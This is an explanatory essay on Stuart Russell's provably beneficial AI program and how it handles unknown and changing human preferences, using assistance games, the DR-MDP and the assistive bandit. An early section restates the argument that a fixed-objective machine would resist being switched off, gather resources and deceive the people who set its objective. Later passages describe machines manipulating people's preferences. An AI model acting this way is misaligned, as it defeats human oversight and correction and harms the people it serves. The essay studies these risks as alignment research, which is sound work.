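# How proponents of provably beneficial AI answer the problem of unknown and changing human preferences

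## The provably beneficial AI program and the objection from changing preferences

Provably beneficial AI is a research program that aims to build machines whose designers can show, under stated assumptions, that the machines leave people no worse off by their own preferences. Its main author is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Such a machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it does not know at the start and has to learn, mostly from what people do.

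The program depends heavily on human preferences, but people often don't know what they want. What they want also changes over the years, and a machine that spends enough time around a person may help change it. It is then unclear what the machine should learn. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the book-length case for the program, Russell names this worry plasticity, meaning the capacity of human preferences to shift with experience, including experience of machines. He calls it a "serious philosophical challenge" to the idea of provably beneficial AI (p. 189).

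### Why Russell rejects fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Control engineers and statisticians use the same approach when they minimize a cost function or an expected loss. It works well when the objective is right, but Russell argues that outside the laboratory the objective is almost never right. He gives the example of a household robot that has to feed hungry children and finds the refrigerator empty. The robot might cook the cat, because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value.

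This problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A machine with a fixed objective has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. It also has reason to gather resources, and perhaps to deceive the people who set the objective until it is too late for them to interfere. Russell stresses on page 172 that this behavior is part of an optimal plan and requires neither malice nor consciousness. The standard model is therefore safe only if the objective is complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. Russell expects neither condition to hold as AI becomes more powerful.

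The proposed repair is to have machines pursue people's objectives instead of their own. Page 173 of the book puts this as three principles, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

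Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far into the future. Each person has their own, and he does not propose installing one ideal set of values in every machine. The machine gives weight to its own survival only as a means of helping. Russell treats people's choices as evidence of their preferences, though messy evidence. He thinks it would probably be meaningless to say that a preference exists if it made no difference to any choice a person might ever make, even a hypothetical one.

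The approach depends mainly on the machine's uncertainty about the objective. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell adds that this uncertainty matters only because more evidence about the objective can arrive while the machine runs. If none could, the machine could average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as a fixed goal. The prospect of further evidence gives the machine a reason to ask questions, to accept correction, and even, in the program's best-known result, to let a person switch it off.

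Russell describes "provably" as an aspiration rather than a promise. A proof about AI holds in an imaginary world, much as a structural engineer's calculation holds for an infinitely rigid beam, and the skill lies in knowing how far the real world can differ from it before the result fails. But the book labels some assumptions "otherwise we might as well go home." One of them is that humans care about what happens, which Russell takes to mean that they have "roughly coherent" and more or less stable preferences about the future. The objection from changing preferences directly challenges that assumption.

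### The assistance game

The formal core of the program is the assistance game. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer from someone's behavior the reward they seem to be pursuing. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in using those methods directly. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches a person's morning routine should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the older methods treat the person as an expert working alone, but someone who knows that a robot is watching will slow down, explain and demonstrate.

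So they made it a game for two players. Russell's book calls the human Harriet and the robot Robbie, and play goes like this:

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world, s_0, and a preference parameter, θ, which stands for what Harriet wants. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw.
2. Harriet sees θ. Robbie does not.
3. At each time step both see the current state, and each chooses an action.
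4. Both score the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which depends on the state, on Harriet's action a^H, on Robbie's action a^R and on θ. Each sees what the other did.
5. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions. Then steps 3 to 5 repeat. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less.

The players share the payoff but have different information. Robbie learns about θ by Bayesian updating. He starts with a probability for each possible θ. When Harriet acts, he multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that she would have acted this way if she had that θ, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If Harriet accepts a window seat without looking at the seat map, Robbie lowers the probability that she cares much about getting an aisle seat.

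In Russell's example, a paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. Robbie, a robot, initially considers every value of θ equally likely. Harriet first chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.45. Working alone, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would read two staples as a strong liking for staples and make 90 more, worth $49.50 to her, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only $1.00, but Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50, for a total of $51. She gives up ten cents to send a better signal. Two paperclips followed by Robbie's 90 are worth 92θ, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is, so Harriet should switch to two paperclips when θ passes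 51/92, about 55.4 cents. By symmetry, she should switch to two staples below 44.6 cents. Robbie learns only which of three ranges θ lies in from her choice, but that is enough for him to choose well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that such games always have a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and Robbie's belief about θ, so he does not need to remember the whole history. The proof relies on Harriet having just one piece of private information, which she receives once, at the start.

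### What the basic version takes for granted

In the 2016 definition, Harriet knows θ and θ never changes, because the game has "static reward parameters" that only the human observes. The proponents treat both assumptions as simplifications. Russell says on page 174 that a "preference" is an idealization, since nobody is born with their adult preferences, and he keeps the idealization only for the time being. In an endnote on page 317, he suggests that the next elaboration should perhaps be a Harriet who does not yet know some of her preferences or has not yet formed them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the 2016 paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that it was meant as the simplest base case, and that people are actually in a game with many players and "non-stationary rewards".

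Later work has mostly loosened one assumption and kept the other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference differ from round to round, but the human still knows it in each round and acts on it. Both players score each round by that round's preference, which is already a substantive choice because it gives authority to whatever the person wants at the moment. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well, so early behavior is a poor guide to what the person wants. They prove guarantees for some ways of learning from such a person and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. However, they still assume that there is one reward function to find.

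### Preference update and preference change

The two assumptions correspond to two different objections. One is that people do not know their own preferences. There may still be a fact about what Harriet wants, in which case she and Robbie are both trying to find it out. The other is that her preferences change. Robbie could know everything about what Harriet wants today and still not know what to do, because she will want something else next year.

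Russell draws the matching distinction on pages 241 and 242. A preference update happens when Harriet learns more about preferences she already has. For example (mine, not Russell's), Harriet has always lived in a city and thinks she would love the countryside, but then she house-sits in a village for a month and finds the quiet unbearable. Her tastes need not have changed, since she may simply have learned that she was wrong about them.

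A person's preferences change when they come to want something different, rather than discover what they already wanted. Suppose Harriet dislikes running, but a friend persuades her to go along every week, and a year later she feels out of sorts on any day without a run (this example is also the report's own). She was right that she disliked running before, but her preference has since changed. Russell's extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery, which can change what a person wants without giving them any evidence about what they want.

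It is not always clear whether a case is a change or an update. Someone could say that Harriet was always the kind of person who would love running after a year of it, and that she has merely discovered this. Described that way, almost any change looks like an update. Robbie has a more practical problem, since he works from behavior, and in both stories he sees a woman who used to choose one thing and now chooses another.

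Russell argues that changing preferences raise two problems that unknown preferences do not. First, it is unclear which preferences should govern a decision: the ones Harriet has when she makes it, or the ones she will have while living with the result. Doctors already face this problem, because people's wishes about medical treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Second, it is hard to see why a rational person would ever choose to change their preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would make her prefer B, then having that experience would lead her to choose what she now does not want.

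A useful machine cannot leave people's preferences untouched either. Biology fixes a few of them, such as the wish to avoid pain and hunger, but Russell traces most of the rest to family and culture. Children may work out what their parents and peers want by watching them, and then adopt those wants. Adults' preferences keep changing under the influence of media, employers and friends. Every experience changes people's preferences a little, and a useful machine changes their experiences. The worry is that a machine whose job is to satisfy preferences might do better by making them easier to satisfy.

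### A notation for preferences that change

The assistance game cannot represent any of this, because its θ is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which θ can change. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. The machine looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

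The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a whole family. In symbols it is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where:

- S is the set of states of the world, and s_t is the state at time t.
- Θ is the set of values the preference parameter can take, and θ_t is its value at time t, that is, what the person wants then.
- A is the set of actions open to the machine, and a_t is the action it takes at time t.
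- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of the next state and the next preference parameter, given the present ones and the machine's action.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward for a step as judged by a person with preferences θ. There is one such function for each θ.

T is the important part because it represents the machine's influence on people: the action a_t helps determine their next preference parameters, θ_{t+1}. A trajectory ξ is the ordered sequence of states, actions and preference parameters over H steps. A utility function U(ξ) gives each trajectory one overall score, and choosing U means choosing whose judgment determines that score.

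Harriet's running shows how much that choice matters (my own example, with invented numbers). θ is either D (she dislikes running) or L (she likes it). A run is worth −2 under R_D and +3 under R_L, and a week without a run is worth 0 under both. The state records how many runs she has done, and θ changes from D to L after two. Robbie books one run a week for four weeks, so θ is D for the first two runs and L for the last two.

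| Who judges the four runs | Total |
|---|---|
| Harriet as she was at the start (D throughout) | −8 |
| Harriet as she ends up (L throughout) | +12 |
| Harriet as she is each week | +2 |
| Any of these, if Robbie books nothing | 0 |

Under Harriet's initial preferences, Robbie should not book the runs, but under the other two rows he should. More information about her would not settle the question, because the example already contains everything there is to know. Carroll and colleagues make the same simplification throughout, assuming that the machine knows every reward function and how preferences change. Their model also treats the human as part of what the machine acts on, rather than as a second player, as in the assistance game. They argue that assuming full knowledge makes their conclusions stronger, because the difficulty remains even without uncertainty.

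Carroll and colleagues argue that folding θ into the state, which would give an ordinary MDP, would not tell anyone which evaluation should count. More awkwardly, they let θ stand for a "cognitive state" that includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because present methods for learning rewards cannot reliably tell these apart. They would rather not count a new belief, or a full stomach after breakfast, as a change of reward function, but their notation does not rule this out. A change in θ_t therefore does not by itself show whether Harriet has updated her preferences or changed them.

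### The proponents and their replies

Most of the people behind these ideas have worked at Berkeley. Besides Russell, they include the roboticists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel; Hadfield-Menell, who took a doctorate there under all three before moving to MIT; and Micah Carroll, who led the DR-MDP paper. They have no single answer to the objection. Russell replies that it causes no particular problem if people don't know their preferences, since human and machine can learn about them together. He adds that the preferences in question are over whole future lives, not between half-described options. A person's feelings at each moment may also conflict with what they later remember and choose, and Russell answers that no law requires preferences to be a sum of momentary pleasures. The first reply to the problem of changing preferences is that machines should follow the current preferences of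 the people now living instead of fixing them permanently. Russell also suggests that machines could learn meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how their preferences may acceptably be changed. Other work by the group tries to remove the machine's incentive to manipulate people, or compares rules for weighing a person's past, present and future selves. Russell's later essay still lists the plasticity of preferences among the open research problems, and Carroll and colleagues, after comparing eight candidate objectives, conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist.

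## Preferences people do not yet know

Preferences that people don't yet know are easier for the program to handle than preferences that change. Russell thinks that being unsure of your own preferences "does not cause any particular problems" for the approach (p. 237), because Harriet and Robbie can both observe her reactions to things. Robbie might even discover before Harriet does that she has a strong genetic disposition to hate the taste of durian.

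### Durians and Go positions

Durian is a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. Russell writes that he avoided trying it before the book came out so that he could truthfully say he didn't know whether he would like it. There is a fact about whether he would, and he could find out by eating some, or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love it and people who can't stand it, but not by thinking harder.

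He later discovered that the philosopher Laurie Paul had already used durian to make the same point. According to his endnote, Paul suggests that uncertainty about one's own preferences is fatal for decision theory, the mathematical account of rational choice, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew disagrees. A small calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not from the book, shows why Pettigrew's view is attractive. Harriet is buying an ice cream. Vanilla is worth 20 to her. Durian is worth 100 if she likes it and −80 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Tasting the durian before she chooses has a value of −1.

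- If she orders durian blind, she can expect ½ × 100 + ½ × (−80) = 10.
- If she orders vanilla, she gets 20.
- If she tastes the durian first and then orders whichever she prefers, she can expect ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 − 1 = 59.

If p is the probability that Harriet likes durian, then tasting first is worth 80p + 19, ordering durian without tasting it is worth 180p − 80, and vanilla is still worth 20. Tasting first is therefore the best choice whenever p is between 1.25 percent and 99 percent. Robbie can help Harriet without knowing much about what she likes, as long as he notices that she is unsure and offers her a taste.

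The calculation assumes that Harriet can say what each outcome would be worth to her and roughly how likely it is. That seems reasonable for a fruit but less so for emigrating. It also assumes that tasting has little downside. If the downside were greater than 40, she would do better to order vanilla, and she would never find out that she loves durian. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) show in a theoretical model that people who must learn their tastes from experience will learn some of them over time and others never. They add that poor memory and uneven experiences may make the learning harder, and that even people who know they have to learn their tastes don't always avoid the loss. A machine that remembered how earlier tastes went, or made new things easier to try, could plausibly help.

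Russell separates missing facts about oneself, such as whether one would like durian without having tasted it, from a lack of computing power. Shown two Go positions, he can't tell which he prefers, because he can't work out how the game would go from each. Only more computation would help. Human lives have the same problem on a much larger scale. Russell estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement in a lifetime. He calculates that in a year, even a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest one in existence could list every possible sequence of English words only up to a length of eleven. So even someone with perfectly clear tastes wouldn't know which life they would like best. A robot can do some of that computing for a person, although it can't taste durian for them.

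### What a vague choice shows

Most real choices mix these kinds of uncertainty. In Russell's example, a career counselor asks Alice, who is about to leave high school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. Alice doesn't know how she feels about coal dust and book dust. She can't work out how she would make the best of either career, and she isn't sure the local mine will stay open.

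Suppose Alice says "librarian". Russell treats her answer as evidence about her underlying preferences but "not constitutive" of them (p. 236). He therefore rejects a strict reading of the economists' idea of revealed preference, on which her answer would settle that she prefers being a librarian. She may have been thinking mainly about the mine closing. If the counselor then told her that the mine was safe for decades and she switched to mining, her information about the mine would have changed but her preferences would not. For this reason, Russell defines preferences over complete future lives, as if Alice could watch a film of each and pick one. He holds that there is a fact about which she would pick, even though she can't yet say which.

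This definition lets people be wrong about what they want. Harriet might go out of her way to avoid durian, then love it when someone slips it into her fruit salad. Some of her habits rest on experience, and others on prejudice or fear of the unknown. Russell suggests that a tactful Robbie could point out which habits have no experience behind them. But the definition also makes Robbie's work harder. Because Harriet's choices are only evidence of her preferences, he needs some account of how what she wants leads to what she does.

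### The assistive bandit

For the claim that human and machine can learn together, Russell cites *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error. The player faces a row of slot-machine arms, each with its own average payout, and has to find the best one by pulling them. Playing well means trading off exploration of unfamiliar arms against sticking with an arm that has paid well so far. In the assistive version, two players share the work. Each round goes like this:

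1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and decides which arm to pull, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The reward represents how much the person enjoys the result, such as a new desk arrangement. Neither player knows the arms' average rewards at the start. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward lost compared with pulling the best arm every time.

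Helping someone who already knows what they like is easy. If they ask for the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm they have requested most, and the expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, even the best player's expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Helping someone who is still learning is at least as hard as playing an ordinary bandit, because the robot can't see the rewards.

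Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can still help under a fairly weak condition: the person must request the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot makes sure that every arm keeps getting tried, though less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most. With this policy, the average regret per round goes to zero. The exploration helps a person who might have settled on an arm too early, and following their most frequent request reduces the effect of their random mistakes.

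A robot that mistakes a learner for an expert can keep her from finding out what she likes. Suppose Harriet knows vanilla ice cream well, gets one unusually bad durian, and asks for vanilla from then on. If Robbie treats her requests as informed and always serves her most frequent choice, neither of them will ever try durian again. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap has a positive probability of occurring in a game with one known and one unknown arm.

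They then tested the idea on simulated people in games with four arms and 50 rounds, where each pull paid either one or zero. They trained a neural network to act as the robot for each of several ways of learning:

- An ε-greedy learner usually picks the arm with the best record, and picks at random 10 percent of the time.
- A win-stay-lose-shift learner repeats an arm that has just paid and otherwise switches to another at random.
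- A Thompson sampler picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.
- An upper-credible-limit learner favors arms whose payout could plausibly be high, with some noise. Researchers have used this rule as a model of how people play bandits.
- A Gittins index player follows a rule that is optimal for a closely related game.

The changes in total reward that Chan and colleagues report, compared with the same learner playing alone, are:

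| How the person learns | Robot has the right model of the learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the robot helped all four of the imperfect learners. It slightly hurt the Gittins player, who had almost no room to improve, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot. When the robot assumed that the person already knew what they liked, it did more harm than good in every case but one. For three of the five kinds of learner, its estimate of the payouts was also worse after watching five choices than at the start.

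### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Win-stay-lose-shift had the biggest gain in the table, though it is a poor strategy for someone playing alone. A lone player who uses it never settles on the best arm, so their regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. But Robbie can infer Harriet's rewards from her requests when she plays this way. If he served durian last time and she asks for it again, she liked it, and if she asks for anything else, she didn't. Since rewards are either one or zero, he knows exactly what she received and can play as well as if he had seen the rewards himself. In the experiment, this team had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best player without help.

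A Thompson sampler does far better alone in the long run, but it deliberately randomizes its choices, so Robbie can't tell whether a switch reflects a bad experience or chance. Chan and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound. If the chance that the robot picks a wrong arm at time t is at most f(t), then the person's suggestions so far must carry at least (1 − f(t)) log N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and a 10 percent error rate, the minimum is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, the more information a learner's early choices carried about the best arm, the lower the team's regret (a correlation of −0.82).

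*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar effect outside bandit problems, using the example of a person choosing whether to pass near a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so watching them reveals nothing about their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and reveals their preference by heading for the reward they like better.

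When Harriet follows win-stay-lose-shift, the team does well because Robbie treats her request as a report on her last ice cream and then serves whatever he thinks best. This is uncomfortable, since she may ask for vanilla and get durian. Chan and colleagues also tried versions in which the person's own choices take effect, either because the person and the robot take turns or because the robot decides to let the person act. The robot's help still worked for several of the learners, but win-stay-lose-shift became much less appealing, because the person now gets the results of choices that are useful mainly as signals.

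The paper is good evidence, within limits, for Russell's reply to the problem of unknown preferences. The people are simulated, as the paper acknowledges. The average payouts never change, whatever the robot does, so there is always a fixed fact about what the person likes. Most importantly, the robot does best when someone has told it how the person learns. The ε-greedy learner gained only when the robot had exactly the right model, and robots trained to help any of the other four kinds of learner made the ε-greedy learner worse off. In a follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) found that a robot could correct for a person's excessive caution, but that robot also started with a model of the caution and could see the rewards.

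### Why behavior alone cannot reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine observing only people's behavior can't work out both what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it, however much data it has.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The behavior is a policy π, so p(R) = π. The machine has to recover p and R from π. They generously assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

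Even then, for every reward function there is some planner that would produce the observed behavior. Harriet, who never eats durian, might dislike it and choose well, love it and choose terribly, or have no preferences about anything and act from fixed reflexes. Her behavior is the same in all three cases. Seeing her grimace at a taste would help only if Robbie assumed that people grimace at things they dislike.

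An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior has to contain the information in π, because applying p to R produces π. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
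- The person wants only to do whatever they are doing at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and picks the worst action every time.

A sensible explanation needs much more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what a person will pay and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it, and they label it a conjecture. Their result about reversed preferences doesn't depend on it. Flipping the sign of the reward function in the correct explanation of a person, and making the planner minimize wherever it used to maximize, gives the same behavior with a program that is barely longer. A machine therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether to give people what they want or the exact opposite.

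More data doesn't help, because the machine in this argument already has all possible behavioral data. It needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They think this is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and their judgments often agree, so they must share such assumptions. If researchers could find a small set of them, a machine might be able to infer the rest.

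### The program's answer: study the mistakes

Russell accepts that Robbie can't assume Harriet is rational. When Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. The sensible inference is that he wanted to win but couldn't compute the right move, not that he wanted to lose. Russell concludes that a machine has to understand something about the thinking behind people's behavior, and he calls this a "very serious research problem" for AI, psychology and neuroscience (p. 233).

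He suggests starting from the fact that people rarely compare all the futures open to them. They work inside nested routines, so someone halfway through typing a sentence doesn't consider burning down the house for the insurance money. Robbie needs to know which routine Harriet is in before he reads much into what she does. He also needs to take her emotions into account. If Harriet slaps ten-year-old Alice in fury, Robbie should usually attribute it to anger and poor self-control rather than a taste for cruelty. People make such inferences partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which machines can't do because they don't have a human mind to run the simulation on.

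This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't fully answer Armstrong and Mindermann. A psychologist who calls Lee Sedol's move a mistake has already assumed that he wanted to win. Psychologists could describe the move in greater detail by running more experiments, but they would still have to make that assumption. Nobody would question it in this case. A similar assumption is much less safe when Harriet turns down a promotion, and observers may disagree about whether she is being timid or wise. So Russell's third principle, that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about preferences, has to be supplemented with assumptions that connect behavior to preferences, and any proof that a machine is beneficial will depend on those assumptions.

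Some of the program's researchers have tried to keep those assumptions to a minimum. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated whether a machine could learn people's biases from data. Others have worked on better models of human behavior. For *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. The most useful models of the player combined imitation of human play with a search through possible moves. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158, and the share of the house they finished rose from about 71 to 80 percent. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions in a separate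 study. The work helps with predicting imperfect people, but because the player sees the full plan from the start, it doesn't help with people who don't yet know what house they want.

### Assistants for people who are still deciding

Researchers outside the program took up that problem directly in 2026, mostly in work on chatbots. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. The assistant asks what tone they want, but they can't say. They find out only by seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. An open question doesn't help here, just as it wouldn't help to ask Russell about durian, because the person doesn't yet know the answer.

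Kim and colleagues trained two small language models to help users discover preferences they do not yet know. Each simulated user has a tree of wishes running from vague to specific, and can express a wish only after discovering it. The model earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover, and loses up to a point for being long-winded. The trained models uncovered around 10 percent more of these wishes than the best alternatives, in conversations about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people, participants were more satisfied and finished faster. Instructing an ordinary model to help users discover their wishes, without further training, sometimes made it worse, because it asked questions that users couldn't answer.

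In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) divide a product's features by what a buyer needs to form a view. Buyers can state a preference about price as soon as they are asked. They need an example for other features, such as the taste of durian, and an explanation for some, such as the difference between two fabrics. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed an example or an explanation for at least one. Participants then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after an example and 75 percent after an explanation.

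Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to help the user form them. No model got above 56 percent in any product category, though newer models may do better. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations. When the researchers replaced one model's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

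Both papers support Russell's view that a machine can help people find out what they want, and both share his assumption that people already have preferences to discover. Saracay and colleagues write about users who "construct" their preferences, but each simulated user has a target item from the start, taken from something that a real customer bought or rated highly. That treats a purchase as the truth about what the customer wanted, when on Russell's account it is only evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant can only bring out wishes that the user is already disposed to have. They note that some people may start with no direction, and that an assistant would then have more influence over what those people come to want.

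Russell's reply works best for durian, because biology has probably settled whether Harriet likes it before she tastes it. It is weaker where the order in which Robbie shows her the options would change what she wants, because he is then shaping her preference as well as helping her learn it. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that estimate their own uncertainty, suggests that a future assistant might learn that a user has "no single stable preference". It also points to research on directing exploration toward uncertainty that is still shrinking, which would give Robbie a reason to stop offering spoonfuls when they no longer teach him anything. But he would still have to decide what to serve, and the basic assistance game can't guide that choice, because it assumes that Harriet has a θ for him to find.

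## Preferences over whole future lives

Russell claims that Harriet has preferences even when she can't say what they are. He bases this claim on a comparison of whole lives, which he describes on page 26 of *Human Compatible*. In this thought experiment, you watch two movies, each showing a future life you might lead, in enough detail that watching it amounts to a virtual experience. Russell claims that you could then say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent.

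People can't rank lives because it is too hard to compute how each one would go. The movies remove this difficulty by showing the viewer each life.

### The two movies

Russell concedes in an endnote that nobody could carry out the experiment. In real choices, people get only a brief summary, as Alice did from her career counselor, so they are comparing two probability distributions over complete futures, each assuming that they will make the best of whatever happens. He expects that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the movies had shown every detail. You might not be able to predict your choice, even from a plot summary, but he holds that there is an answer "based on who you are now" (p. 237), just as there is an answer to whether you will like durian.

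He also says the claim may be stronger than he needs. If the goal is only to stop machines from causing a catastrophe, adults only need to be able to recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it to them in detail. The theory also allows for some inconsistency in preferences. Suppose you prefer plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza you get, you would rather have another. But if you prefer any of the three to no pizza, a robot can serve that part of your preferences by bringing you one.

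### Later tastes as part of the life

The movies show what Harriet comes to want as well as what happens to her. In the notation of the DR-MDP, her present ranking of lives is a utility function U_0(ξ) over trajectories. The subscript 0 indicates that Harriet today is the judge. Her later preferences, θ_1, θ_2 and so on, are part of the life ξ that she is judging. Robbie looks for the policy π with the highest expected utility, E_π[U_0(ξ)].

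This differs from scoring each future week by today's tastes, which gave Harriet's four runs a total of −8. Someone who dislikes running may still prefer a life in which she comes to love it. U_0 can represent that preference, since it doesn't have to be a sum of weekly scores or momentary pleasures.

Now suppose that Harriet is a lawyer who is thinking about farming (the example and its numbers are illustrative, not Russell's). She gives a score of 5 to a life as a contented lawyer, 7 to a life in which she becomes a farmer and grows to love it, and 1 to a life in which she becomes a farmer and hates it. If p is the probability that she would grow to love farming, the expected score for farming is 7p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 6p, which is more than 5 when p is above two-thirds. If p is one-half, she should stay a lawyer unless she can find out more. A trial season that reliably told her whether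 she would grow to love farming or hate it would raise her expected score from 5 to 6, so it would be worth doing if the trial itself lowered her score by less than 1.

Harriet's later tastes matter a lot here, since they account for the difference between the 7 and the 1. But her later enthusiasm as a happy farmer counts only because Harriet today cares whether she ends up happy.

She can also care about how her preferences change. Suppose Robbie could make her love farming by filling her news feed with idyllic pictures of rural life and hiding everything good about the law. She might give that life a 2, even though she would be just as happy farming in it as in the life she scored at 7. Robbie would then have no reason to change her preferences this way.

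The same approach helps with Russell's puzzle about why a rational person would ever choose to change their preferences. The choice looks perverse when Harriet compares two jobs, but it can make sense when she ranks whole lives. By her present standards, she may rank "farming and loving it" above "practicing law and liking it", even if she would be miserable farming with her present tastes.

But a utility function this flexible is harder to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the person likes apples better. But if any whole sequence can have its own utility, the purchases are equally consistent with valuing exactly that sequence and nothing else. They add that a long list of comparisons between trajectories would give a machine little guidance in a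 new situation. Robbie therefore needs a compact model of what Harriet cares about in a life, and the two movies don't provide one.

### Whose evaluation counts

Harriet's present ranking isn't the only function of the trajectory that Robbie could use. He could instead ask how much the Harriet who ends up living each life would value it. With more invented numbers, and assuming that the different Harriets score on a common scale:

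| Life | Score from Harriet today | Score from the Harriet who lives it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays a contented lawyer | 5 | 9 |
| Becomes a farmer and grows to love it | 7 | 8 |
| Becomes a farmer and hates it | 1 | 0 |

If Robbie were certain that Harriet would love farming, he would help her leave the law under the middle column and keep her there under the last column, even though he would have the same complete information about her later tastes in both cases.

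This is why Carroll and colleagues think that folding θ into the state doesn't help, even with one reward function for the enlarged state. Each step has a θ_t before it and a θ_{t+1} after it, and the step may get a different reward under each. The most natural reading is to use θ_t, which amounts to satisfying whatever the person wants at each moment and ignores θ_{t+1} without giving a reason. The other reading leaves the choice between them open, so enlarging the state hasn't settled anything.

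They also prove that the conversion always works once someone has chosen a utility function U(ξ). The proof puts the whole history into the state and gives a reward of U(ξ) at the last step, with no reward before then. The best policies in the resulting ordinary MDP are exactly the best policies under U. Any problem with changing preferences can therefore become a problem with a fixed objective, but the theorem takes U as given.

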